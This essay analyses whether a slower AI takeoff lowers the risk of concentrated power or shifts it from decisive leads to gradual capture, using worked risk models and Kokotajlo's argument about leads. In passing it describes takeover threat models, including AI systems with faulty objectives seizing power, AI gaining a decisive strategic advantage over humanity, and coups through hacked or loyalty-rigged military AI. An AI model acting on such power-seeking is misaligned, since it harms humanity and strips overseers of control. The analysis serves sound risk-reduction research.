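# Does a slower AI takeoff reduce the risk of concentrated power, or only change how it happens?

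## Takeoff speed, decisive leads and gradual capture

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. A government or company that gets through this period well before everyone else might be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world, and a slower takeoff looks safer in that respect. But small groups also gather power gradually, through wealth, public office and control over what people read and hear, and AI could help them do so even if nobody is far ahead.

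The claim under test is that a slow takeoff makes it less likely that one actor gains a lead large enough to dominate the world, but also leaves years in which a few people or groups can accumulate power without such a lead. Total risk might therefore depend little on takeoff speed, even though the risk from each route depends on it a great deal.

The idea that slow progress keeps rivals close is old. Kokotajlo (2019), who disputes it, paraphrases its defenders as expecting something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects, competitors only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions forming to balance whoever is in front. Work on the gradual concentration of power is mostly a separate literature. The inference that the risks of a decisive lead and of gradual concentration might roughly cancel comes from reading the two literatures together rather than from any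 one author.

### Two clocks for a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), measured takeoff in clock time, from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, gives his three bands: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the process as a ratio:

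rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work drives most of its improvement, and each gain in ability adds to the effort available for the next. In this feedback loop, called an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI systems and capability growth accelerates.

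Grace used Google to show how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. Suppose Google makes searching the internet 10% faster. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and drove their cars, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and this feedback loop would start to matter. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but Grace set out his argument premise by premise and did not think it held.

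Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by economic output instead. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he counts a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological jumps, records a further condition that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval. A slow takeoff can also still come soon. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the word leads people to confuse how smooth the transition is with how soon it comes, and favors the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

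Christiano cared about the distinction because it affects what the world will look like when very powerful AI arrives. He expected weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then. According to him, people who expect a fast takeoff picture a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to get an overwhelming advantage.

Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can give different results for the same takeoff. Suppose the AI systems of one laboratory take over its research in January and far exceed its scientists by June. Regulators still have to approve the drugs the systems design, factories need robots that nobody has built yet, and insurers have not settled who pays for mistakes. Economic output barely changes that year. The takeoff took five months by Bostrom's measure. It would count as slow by Christiano's if the economy then absorbed the technology over a decade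 and output doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

How long such a lag would last is uncertain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that productivity gains from electrification came to American factories as a sector two to four decades after the first adoption, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Economic change can also look more sudden than the technical progress behind it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an AI sector that advances steadily but is too small to show up in economic figures until shortly before it becomes transformative.

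From here on, "takeoff speed" refers to capability, and the spread of AI through the economy is named separately. Sarma and colleagues describe the rapid view as years of progress compressed into months or weeks, and the gradual view as a path that unfolds over years. Most of the disagreement therefore falls within Bostrom's moderate band, and his outer bands are of limited use here. "Fast" will mean weeks or months, and "slow" will mean several years or longer.

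### What counts as a decisive lead

Bostrom calls an overwhelming lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* repeats the definition: "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without using it. The advantage required also changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

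Clear historical cases are hard to find. In the discussion under Grace's next instalment, *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested Cortés and Pizarro as examples, since each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from epidemics, captured rulers and many local rebels. Kokotajlo answered that an advanced AI could find local allies too.

The same reader suggested that the United States might have been able to dominate the world just after 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Another reader doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from enormous losses in 1941 and 1942. Grace replied that even if the country could have done it, any small group involved would have found it hard. A country's lead concentrates power in a few people only if somebody inside the country captures that lead or its rulers are already free of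 checks.

### Concentration among humans, and two other outcomes

*Extreme power concentration* means that a small group of humans, using AI, holds unchecked power over the decisions that matter for everyone else. The world today is unequal but far from this extreme. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration* for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion. She adds that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

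Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give a stricter definition with three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, which they define, following Max Weber, as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Second, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A billionaire who buys one election and loses the next would meet the first condition and perhaps the second, but not the third.

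People disagree about how small the group must be. In a companion post, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that some people worry mainly about unchecked power held by one person or a handful, while others also worry about it being held by hundreds or thousands. The difference affects any estimate of the risk, because rule by several thousand people is easier to achieve than rule by a single dictator.

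Two related outcomes need separate treatment. One is a takeover by AI systems themselves. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) analyses a version in which systems with faulty objectives seek power because it helps them pursue those objectives, and eventually they permanently disempower more or less all of humanity. The other is a general loss of human influence from which no human group gains. People and institutions leave more and more decisions to AI systems, until even rich and highly placed people no longer have control.

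Suppose AI systems write a country's budget every year and the public has no say. If a president and ten associates can order the systems to change it, power has concentrated among humans. If the systems override everyone to pursue their own goals, they have taken over. A third possibility is that all humans have lost influence together, because every ministry follows the systems' advice when its foreign competitors do the same, and the president is no freer to depart from it than anyone else.

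Hadshar's post records two complaints about distinguishing human takeover from AI takeover, that most real scenarios would mix human and AI power-seeking and look unclear at the time, and that most of the value of the future would be lost either way. Even if the outcomes are similarly bad, they may have different causes, so takeoff speed may affect the risk of each differently. People often use "gradual disempowerment" for a general loss of human influence, but Hadshar lists its dynamics among the threats to study when combating concentration of power in human hands, since a process that weakens most people may leave a few in charge.

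### Speed, lead and seizure

Discussions of takeoff tend to run several questions together. The opening of Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is an example: it presents fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group and sets it against continuous acceleration, so that a single term covers both how quickly capability grows and how few people have it. For the study of concentrated power it helps to ask three things separately:

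- Is takeoff fast or slow?
- Does the route to power need a large lead over everyone else?
- Is the final seizure sudden, over within days or weeks, or does it stretch over years?

None of the authors named so far proposes this classification. Stead and Hobbs come closest. They distinguish between gaining unequal access to AI gradually, rapidly or instantaneously, but this describes how an actor gets its advantage, not how it then takes power. The three questions allow eight combinations of answers, and each has at least one example that makes sense.

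| Route to power | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Large lead, sudden seizure | A laboratory's AI leaps ahead in a month, and the laboratory's head uses it to disable every rival army within a week | A state builds up its lead over ten years, then disarms its rivals within a week |
| Large lead, gradual seizure | A state pulls far ahead in a few months and spends years turning that into industrial and military dominance | One country's economy outgrows all the others over two decades, until its few rulers set the terms of trade and security |
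| No large lead, sudden seizure | Several states come out of a hectic half-year with equally strong AI, and one president turns the army's systems on the legislature | Midway through a fifteen-year takeoff, officers order an automated army, no better than its neighbours', to seize the capital |
| No large lead, gradual seizure | Takeoff ends within a year with ten firms level, and over the following decades their owners buy up the press and the political parties | Voters grow richer every year while a handful of oligarchs come to decide policy |

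A sudden coup can happen even during a slow takeoff, though this is easy to overlook because people associate sudden seizures of power with sudden progress. The officers need command of the AI systems their own country already relies on, not better AI than any foreign rival has. Stead and Hobbs explain that this command can change hands in an instant if someone hacks the systems, builds in loyalty to particular people, or seizes control of them by policy, force or coercion. For this reason 80,000 Hours, in *AI-enabled power grabs*, recommends that military AI have safeguards against taking part in coups, including several independent authorisations for extreme actions. Such a coup gives the officers control of one country, and it concentrates power worldwide only if that country already dominates the others or comes to do so.

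A group with a large AI lead could gain dominance gradually rather than through a sudden strike. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a scenario in which a small initial advantage widens rapidly once one group automates AI research and development. The leading side then interferes with its adversaries' AI projects and builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. The intelligence explosion is fast in this scenario, but turning the lead into dominance can take much longer.

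Hadshar described the oligarch scenario in an interview on 80,000 Hours. The candidate who offers people the best material benefits wins, and people go along because they are getting rich, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes the flow of information. This does not require a slow takeoff, since it could also happen in the years after a fast one, provided that the takeoff left no single winner and did not destroy the institutions through which oligarchs work.

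The claim under test is a comparison between routes to concentrated power that need a large lead and *gradual capture*, in which wealth, offices and control of information collect in a few hands over years without such a lead. Sudden coups that need no lead fit neither category, but an estimate of how total risk changes with takeoff speed has to include them too.

### Cruxes

A *crux* is an uncertain question whose answer would change an estimate or a decision. Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether to drive to a meeting or take the train. Both would drive if the motorway were open and take the train if it were closed, but one thinks it is open and the other thinks it is closed. Whether the motorway is open is their crux, and checking the traffic report would settle it. The price of parking may also be uncertain, but it is not a crux if it wouldn't change either colleague's plans.

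Sarma and colleagues use the idea to sort disagreements about advanced AI, and they treat how fast capabilities improve and how fast AI spreads through the economy as separate cruxes. They say the most helpful evidence on the speed of capability gains would be the share of frontier AI research that AI systems carry out. They add that this share would need careful interpretation, because more automation might be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress.

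Whether takeoff speed matters for power concentration depends on the decision being made. Even if the total risk were the same under a fast and a slow takeoff, speed would matter to someone choosing whether to guard against one laboratory gaining a decisive lead or against someone gradually buying control of the state, though not to someone who only wanted to know the total risk.

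## What it means for one route to substitute for another

Two routes to concentrated power are substitutes if a change that lowers the probability of one raises the probability of the other. If a slower takeoff makes a decisive lead less likely but gradual capture more likely, total risk may fall, stay level or rise, depending on which change is larger. The cause of these changes also matters, because it determines whether blocking one route reduces total risk.

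### When total risk does not depend on takeoff speed

Suppose that takeoff is either fast or slow, and let p be the probability that it is fast. Then:

total risk = p × (risk if fast) + (1 − p) × (risk if slow)

Each risk in brackets is the chance of extreme power concentration by any route, given that speed. The same formula in another order is:

total risk = (risk if slow) + p × (risk if fast − risk if slow)

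The slope in p is therefore the difference between the two conditional risks. If they are equal, total risk is the same whatever anyone believes about takeoff speed. This holds even if both risks are large and come from different routes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff carries a 20% risk of concentrated power through a decisive lead and a 5% risk through gradual capture, while a slow takeoff carries risks of 4% and 18%. Each percentage is the chance that power concentrates by that route first, so we can add them without double counting. The total risk is 25% for a fast takeoff and 22% for a slow one.

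| | Fast takeoff has a 20% chance | Fast takeoff has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-based route | 7.2% | 16.8% |
| Gradual capture | 15.4% | 7.6% |
| Total | 22.6% | 24.4% |
| Total if gradual capture in a slow takeoff is 8% instead of 18% | 14.6% | 22.4% |

As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the lead-based part of the risk more than doubles and the gradual part halves, but the total rises by only 1.8 percentage points. Two forecasters at opposite ends of this range would disagree about which danger is greater but give almost the same overall risk.

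The bottom row of the table changes only one input, setting gradual capture in a slow takeoff to 8%. The total then rises by 7.8 points over the same range of p, to about one and a half times its starting value. The near-balance in the original example is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest change in either can upset it. If gradual capture in a slow takeoff were 22%, a slow takeoff would be more dangerous than a fast one.

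*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, discusses this kind of sensitivity, mainly for AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. It suggests that errors in a parameter may matter less if the model's output hardly changes when that parameter varies widely. It also warns that where data are sparse, small changes in assumptions can produce large differences in results. Both points apply to the invented example, where an error in p has little effect on the estimate of total risk, but only if the figures for gradual capture are about right.

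A single number can express how far the routes offset each other. The *offset ratio*, a term coined for this argument, compares a slow takeoff with a fast one:

offset ratio = (rise in the probability of all other routes) / (fall in the probability of the lead-based route)

In the original example, gradual capture rises by 13 points and the lead-based route falls by 16, so the ratio of the rise to the fall is 0.81. If the probability of gradual capture in a slow takeoff is only 8%, it rises by 3 points and the ratio is 0.19. At a ratio of 1, the rise fully offsets the fall, and above 1, a slow takeoff is riskier. The ratio is negative if a slower takeoff also makes the other routes less likely, which might happen when routes reinforce each other.

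The ratio has a simple relation to the slope of total risk:

risk if fast − risk if slow = (fall in the lead-based route) × (1 − offset ratio)

A fall of 16 points and a ratio of 0.81 give a 3-point difference in total risk, which matches the totals of 25% and 22%. The size of the fall matters as much as the ratio. If a slow takeoff cut the lead-based risk from 2% to 1% and changed nothing else, the ratio would be zero, but total risk would depend very little on takeoff speed.

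"All other routes" includes sudden coups that need no lead. Suppose their probability is 2% in a fast takeoff and 5% in a slow one, because a longer takeoff gives plotters more opportunities. The probability of all other routes now rises by 16 points, so the offset ratio is exactly 1 and the total is 27% at either speed. Leaving this fairly small route out of the estimate would make a full offset look partial.

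Comparing only fast and slow takeoffs can also miss a higher risk between them. Suppose that in an intermediate takeoff, lasting a year or two, the lead-based risk is 16%, because a lead of a few months is still a large part of the takeoff. Suppose also that the risk of gradual capture is 17%, because a few people have time to entrench themselves while legislatures are still drafting rules. The total is 33%, well above the total for a fast or a slow takeoff.

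In this version, slowing a takeoff from a few months to two years raises total risk by 8 points, with an offset ratio of 3. Slowing it further to ten years lowers total risk by 11 points, with a ratio of about 0.08. Comparing only the fastest and slowest takeoffs gives a ratio of 0.81, which would suggest that speed makes little difference. The middle speed could instead be the safest if it gave rivals enough time to catch up but oligarchs too little time to consolidate. So even if two speeds carry similar total risk, a speed between them could be more dangerous or safer than both.

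### Mix, displacement and pre-emption

An offset ratio close to 1 can arise in several ways. The simplest is that the mix of routes differs between fast and slow takeoffs, which can happen without anyone changing plans. The head of a laboratory may be the most likely to seize power in a fast takeoff, while an unconnected group of media owners may be the most likely to do so in a slow one.

The length of a takeoff alone can change the mix of routes to concentrated power. If the chance of gradual capture is 2% a year, it comes to about 5% over two and a half years and about 18% over ten. People seeking power have more years in which to succeed, even if they are no more numerous or determined. The forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, which is about AI catastrophe in general, similarly observes that a series of small steps, each with a small risk, is not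 necessarily less dangerous than one giant leap. The post still concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall.

The Global Priorities Project, a research group, expected slow takeoffs to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power in the short term. That is a reason to expect fewer decisive leads, but a weaker reason to expect less concentration overall, because the balance between countries or companies can survive while fewer people come to hold power within each of them.

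In *displacement*, someone reacts to finding one route blocked by turning to another. A general who cannot order an automated army into the capital because its weapons require several independent authorisations might instead run for president and spend a decade filling the courts with allies. Without that safeguard, he would have tried the coup.

The risk that returns through displacement depends on how many blocked power-seekers switch routes and how many of those succeed. Suppose a safeguard blocks a route that had a 20% chance of success. If half of the people it stops turn to gradual capture, and 60% of those succeed, then 6 of the 20 percentage points of risk return. That success rate may be too high. Skill in commanding soldiers is of limited use for gradual methods such as buying newspapers, and an officer who plotted a coup may be in prison. But the owner of a leading AI company has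 money and technology that would be useful on almost any route.

Most existing models of AI risk would not capture this reaction. Jackson and colleagues describe them as snapshots that assume one likely attack and one defensive posture, whereas real attackers change tactics as defences change. They suggest adding time steps and feedback between attack and defence, or simulating individual actors and their responses, but each addition means more parameters to estimate.

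With *pre-emption*, an early seizure of power prevents a later one. If a company's leadership takes over the world in the second year, oligarchs can't gradually take it over by the twelfth. If somebody had stopped the company, the oligarchs might have succeeded. That danger already existed, so nobody would have switched routes.

Pre-emption on its own offsets surprisingly little. Let L be the probability of an early, lead-based seizure, and G the probability that gradual capture would succeed if no such seizure came first. If the two are independent:

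total risk = L + (1 − L) × G

Suppose the chance of lead-based capture (L) is 20%, and the chance of gradual capture if that doesn't happen (G) is 15%. The total risk is 20% plus 80% of 15%, or 32%. A safeguard that removes the lead-based route completely lowers the total to 15%, a drop of 17 points. The safeguard blocks 20 points of risk, but the risk of gradual capture rises from 12% to 15%, which offsets 3 of those 20 points, or 15%.

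That 15% is G. When an early seizure is blocked, gradual capture can still happen later, and it does in a fraction G of those cases. For pre-emption to return four-fifths of the blocked risk, G would have to be 80%. The risk would then be 80% even without any decisive lead, and removing a 20% lead-based risk would cut the total only from 84% to 80%.

The calculation changes if the same conditions tend to favor both routes. Weak courts and a compliant army, for example, might make both an early seizure and later capture more likely. Suppose gradual capture would succeed in half of the cases where a lead-based seizure would have happened, and in 15% of the others. The total risk is still 32% before the safeguard, but it falls only to 22% afterwards, because half of the blocked risk returns through gradual capture. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters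 are independent, and they consider this rarely justified. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has forty-five.

### Competing risks

Medical statisticians have a developed theory of *competing risks*, which *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) defines as events whose occurrence rules out the event of interest. For example, a patient who dies of cancer can no longer die of heart disease. Among patients admitted to hospital with heart failure in Ontario, the paper estimates the chance of dying from cardiovascular causes within five years at 36.8%, compared with 43.0% under a common method that treats other causes of death as absent.

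The 15% for gradual capture in the pre-emption example resembles the 43.0%, since it is the chance in a world without early seizures. Gradual capture can happen only in the 80% of cases in which nobody has already taken over, so its actual chance is 15% of 80%, or 12%. The combined chance of early seizure and gradual capture is therefore 20% plus 12%, or 32%, rather than the 35% that comes from adding 20% and 15%. An expert who gives a probability for gradual capture should therefore say whether it already allows for earlier seizures.

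Pre-emption can be mistaken for protection. Among the same patients, Austin and colleagues found that those with cancer were less likely to die of heart disease during the study. But among patients still alive at any given time, cancer had no association with the rate of cardiac death. Patients with cancer had a lower chance of cardiac death over the study because some died of other causes first, not because cancer protected their hearts. In the same way, a fast takeoff could lower the recorded chance of gradual capture without making any court or newspaper more independent.

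In the original example of a fast and a slow takeoff, nearly all of the offset comes from the mix and very little from pre-emption. If the routes are independent and any lead-based seizure comes first, then without early seizures the probability of gradual capture would rise from 5% to 6.25% in the fast takeoff and from 18% to 18.75% in the slow one. The gap between the two takeoffs would shrink only from 13 percentage points to 12.5.

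Intuition is a poor guide to problems of this kind. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studies independent catastrophes that must all be avoided, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4% to 9% is worth more than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is greater than 4% × 80%. In the first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little weight to how likely each catastrophe was. When risks are small, multiplying the chances of survival gives nearly the same answer as adding up the risks, so this matters most to people who think concentrated power is likely by several routes.

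### A flat total does not make safeguards useless

An offset ratio of 0.81 compares a world with a fast takeoff to one with a slow takeoff, whereas a safeguard against decisive leads acts within whichever world occurs. The ratio therefore doesn't imply that 81% of the benefit of blocking a decisive lead would be lost.

If each year brings a town either a hard winter or a hot summer, and the two kill about as many people, the expected number of deaths barely depends on which one comes. Heating people's homes still saves lives in a cold year, because the people it saves don't die of heat instead.

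The same reasoning applies to the invented percentages. If each takeoff speed has a 50% chance, the total risk is 23.5%. A safeguard that halves the lead-based risk at both speeds would lower the total to 17.5% if only the mix changed. If the routes are independent, pre-emption adds back half a point of the 6 points removed. For the safeguard to achieve nothing, displacement would have to add back the other 5.5 points, so more than nine in ten of the blocked seizures would have to succeed in some other form. It is much more plausible that the safeguard would lose only part of its benefit.

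A safeguard can also fail when total risk depends heavily on takeoff speed. Suppose a fast takeoff is twice as dangerous as a slow one, and a law limits how far any company may get ahead in AI. If the same few billionaires respond by buying political influence, and are just as likely to gain power that way, the law has not reduced the risk. Learning more about takeoff speed would improve the estimate of total risk but would not reveal the law's weakness. Jackson and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking whether a risk has crossed a threshold and asking which mitigation works best. They think the two questions may need different models, because choosing between mitigations requires an accurate account of how each one reduces risk.

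Policies that act on takeoff speed itself are an exception, because they also change the mix. In the original example, a treaty that turns a fast takeoff into a slow one removes 16 points of lead-based risk but adds 13 points of gradual capture, so total risk falls by only 3 points even without displacement.

Even this calculation assumes that the policy changes only the speed of takeoff. The formula for total risk holds the two conditional risks fixed while p varies. That is reasonable when a forecaster reads new evidence and changes her mind about takeoff speed, but less reasonable when a government slows AI down by taking control of the leading laboratories. Taking control would lower p, but it might also give officials new ways to entrench themselves, making the resulting slow takeoff more dangerous than one caused by technical difficulties. A treaty with strong independent inspection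 might instead make a slow takeoff safer.

### An early formal model with two takeoff speeds

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) treats takeoff speed as a choice between two paths, though for a catastrophe other than concentrated power. It uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of conditions that could cause it. Under an AND gate every condition has to hold, and under an OR gate any one is enough. Nuclear engineers used the method on a large scale in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

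The unwanted event in Barrett and Baum's tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI that has gained a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. This requires, among other things, a failure to contain the AI. Containment includes limits on takeoff, which the tree models with an OR gate, so they fail if the limits on either a hard or a soft takeoff fail. A hard takeoff is too fast for humans to intervene, while a soft one is slow enough to allow a good deal of intervention. Either can result from more hardware, faster hardware or better software.

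The OR gate shows one part of the substitution argument, that closing one path leaves the other open. Barrett and Baum give the example of enhancing human abilities, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces. Enhanced humans might keep up with AI during a soft takeoff and prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage, but a hard takeoff would be over too quickly for them to help. In the diagram, this measure therefore acts only on the soft branch.

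Barrett and Baum also describe a trade-off that looks more like substitution. Building the initial AI earlier could make takeoff slower and easier to contain, because hardware and programming tools would be less advanced, but it would also leave less time to design an AI with safe goals. A failure of containment would become less likely and a failure to give the AI safe goals more likely, although both would lead to catastrophe through the AI itself.

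The tree leaves out most of the information needed for the argument about concentrated power. It treats conditions as true or false, without probabilities, so it cannot show how far one path offsets another. Any probabilities added to it would have to reflect that a single takeoff cannot be both hard and soft, which a standard calculation for independent causes would allow. Weighting each path by the probability of that takeoff speed, as the formula for total risk does, avoids this problem.

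The tree does not include gradual capture by humans. Every path to catastrophe in it requires an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A soft takeoff is a slower way for the AI to gain that advantage, whereas the substitution argument depends on a slow takeoff opening a route on which nobody has one. The people in the model also don't try another branch when one is blocked, so the model could represent a different mix of dangers at each takeoff speed, but not one danger displacing another.

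## Does a slower takeoff make a decisive lead less likely?

Gradual capture can offset the benefit of a slower takeoff only if a slower takeoff makes a decisive lead less likely. People usually expect that it does, because rivals have longer to catch up. How much the extra time helps depends on how the leader's head start changes while everyone's AI is improving, and an early argument against the usual view got this wrong.

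### Why rivals might stay close

Suppose one laboratory begins its takeoff six months before the next. If a takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If it lasts five years, the leader is a tenth of the way through when the rival starts, and their takeoffs overlap for four and a half years.

Several things can narrow the gap during those years. Employees change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and spies steal designs. Competitors buy the leader's product and take it apart, or learn from its release that something difficult is possible. A leader that refuses to sell its technology avoids some of this but gives up income that would have paid for more research. If one project still pulls ahead, the others can join forces against it.

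Defenders of this view also argue that large jumps in technology are rare. Without such a jump, they say, a project could overpower the rest of the world only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined.

### How a small lead might be enough

Kokotajlo, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), argued that a decisive lead is possible even if AI progress is continuous. Using Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, he put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to at 30% or more. He was mainly worried about an AI with harmful goals inside the leading project, but people who controlled the leading project's AI could use the same lead.

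Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A chess player with that lead wins about 90% of the time. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

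If a lead of 30 years was enough then, a lead of 3 years should be enough in a world that moves 10 times as fast, and a little under four months should be enough in one that moves 100 times as fast.

He then explains how a project could get that far ahead without out-innovating everybody else. In his model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret, and every project can use whatever is public. Suppose there are 1,000 public discoveries, the leader has 30 secret ones and each rival has 20. The leader can use 1,030 and a rival 1,020, even though the leader made only a small fraction of the total. Access to more discoveries also speeds up research, so the leader's stock of secret discoveries grows faster than any rival's.

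To keep a decisive lead, a project has to protect its secrets for long enough and fund itself without selling them. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people would still work in companies and governments much like today's. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. England once tried and failed to stop its industrial technology from leaving the country, but he considers a whole economy much leakier than an AI project. On funding, DeepMind was then losing around a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept paying.

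In the scenario he sketches, the leading AI companies stop publishing early in the transition. The leader is a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months. He says this is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his multiplier of 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

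Readers also disputed the historical analogy. One argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because Europe could not have supplied it then. Another pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which already made up a sizeable part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year equals about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and its spending would have to double about 17 times to match the whole economy.

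### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument after realising that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead: by the ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks, and by the time the rival needs to catch up.

Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year. The leader is then 3 years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas keep the leader only 0.3 years ahead. It would need 300 to stay 3 years ahead.

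The original argument fails because Kokotajlo shortened the lead required in the faster world but left the leader's own lead in years unchanged. In the slower world, a decisive lead of 30 years corresponds to 300 ideas. In the world that moves 10 times as fast, a decisive lead is 3 years, which is also 300 ideas. A leader that is 30 ideas ahead has a tenth of the lead it needs in both worlds, so acceleration doesn't help it.

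He illustrated the mistake with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks as the cars speed up.

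Kokotajlo concluded that when most progress is shared, keeping a 3-year lead throughout a takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still thought that a decisive lead was possible, for example if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. (This is a share of research and has nothing to do with his earlier 30% probability.)

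One reader offered a second defence of the argument. Technological progress may speed up without secrets leaking any faster, since a spy still needs years to work his way up through a rival organisation. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

Nobody in the exchange combined the two points, but together they give a simple formula:

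lead in time = leader's share of discoveries × years each discovery stays secret

Suppose the world makes 100 relevant discoveries a year, the leader makes 30% of them, and each stays secret for two years. The leader then has 60 secrets at a time. Rivals gain access to about 100 discoveries a year, so they are 0.6 years behind. If the world makes 1,000 discoveries a year instead, the leader has 600 secrets but is still 0.6 years ahead, because the lead in years doesn't depend on the pace of discovery.

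The slower AI progress is, the longer the lead needed for dominance. By Kokotajlo's analogy, a lead of 0.6 years would be decisive if progress ran at 50 times the industrial pace, but far too short at 10 times. Slower progress therefore protects rivals if human institutions determine how long secrets last. But if faster progress makes secrets leak proportionally faster, perhaps because rivals' AI systems can reconstruct them, the leader's actual lead shrinks along with the lead it needs, and slowing progress would make little difference.

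The need for money may also make a lead harder to keep. A critic of the original essay argued that if AI were making the whole economy boom, investors who could afford the leading project one year would be too poor to afford it the next, unless the project sold its technology. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this. A company might avoid the problem by selling the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could solve it more easily by taxing the booming economy to fund a secret project. Even the critic thought that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

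Coalitions may not reliably prevent concentrated power. Kokotajlo observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could defeat the most powerful one if they united, but they rarely do. He expected two or three alliances of roughly equal strength, each run by a few people because a larger group could not keep secrets. Such alliances would prevent a decisive lead but still leave AI under the control of a few executives and directors.

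### How a head start in growth can compound

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a way for a lead to become more important even if it never gets longer in time. Two economies follow the same path, but one started earlier:

follower's output = exp(t^n)

leader's output = exp((t + c)^n)

Here exp(x) means e, or about 2.718, raised to the power x. The head start is c, and n determines whether growth accelerates. Dividing the leader's output by the follower's gives:

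ratio = exp((t + c)^n − t^n)

If n is 1, both economies grow at a constant rate, and the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's is always exp(c), where c is the head start. A head start of 0.5 therefore keeps the leader's economy 1.65 times as large. If n is 2, growth keeps accelerating, and the same head start produces a ratio that rises from 3.5 at t = 1 to 70 at t = 4. The size of the lead depends on how much an economy can grow during the head start, so half a year matters little if output doubles every 20 years and a great deal if it doubles every month.

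The model assumes that the head start never shrinks, which Kokotajlo's correction calls into question. In the last column of the table, the head start falls in proportion to the growth rate, from 0.5 at t = 1 to 0.125 at t = 4. This is roughly what happens to a leader whose stock of secret ideas stays the same while progress speeds up.

| Time | Constant growth, constant head start | Accelerating growth, constant head start | Accelerating growth, shrinking head start |
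|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 1.65 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| t = 2 | 1.65 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| t = 4 | 1.65 | 70 | 2.8 |

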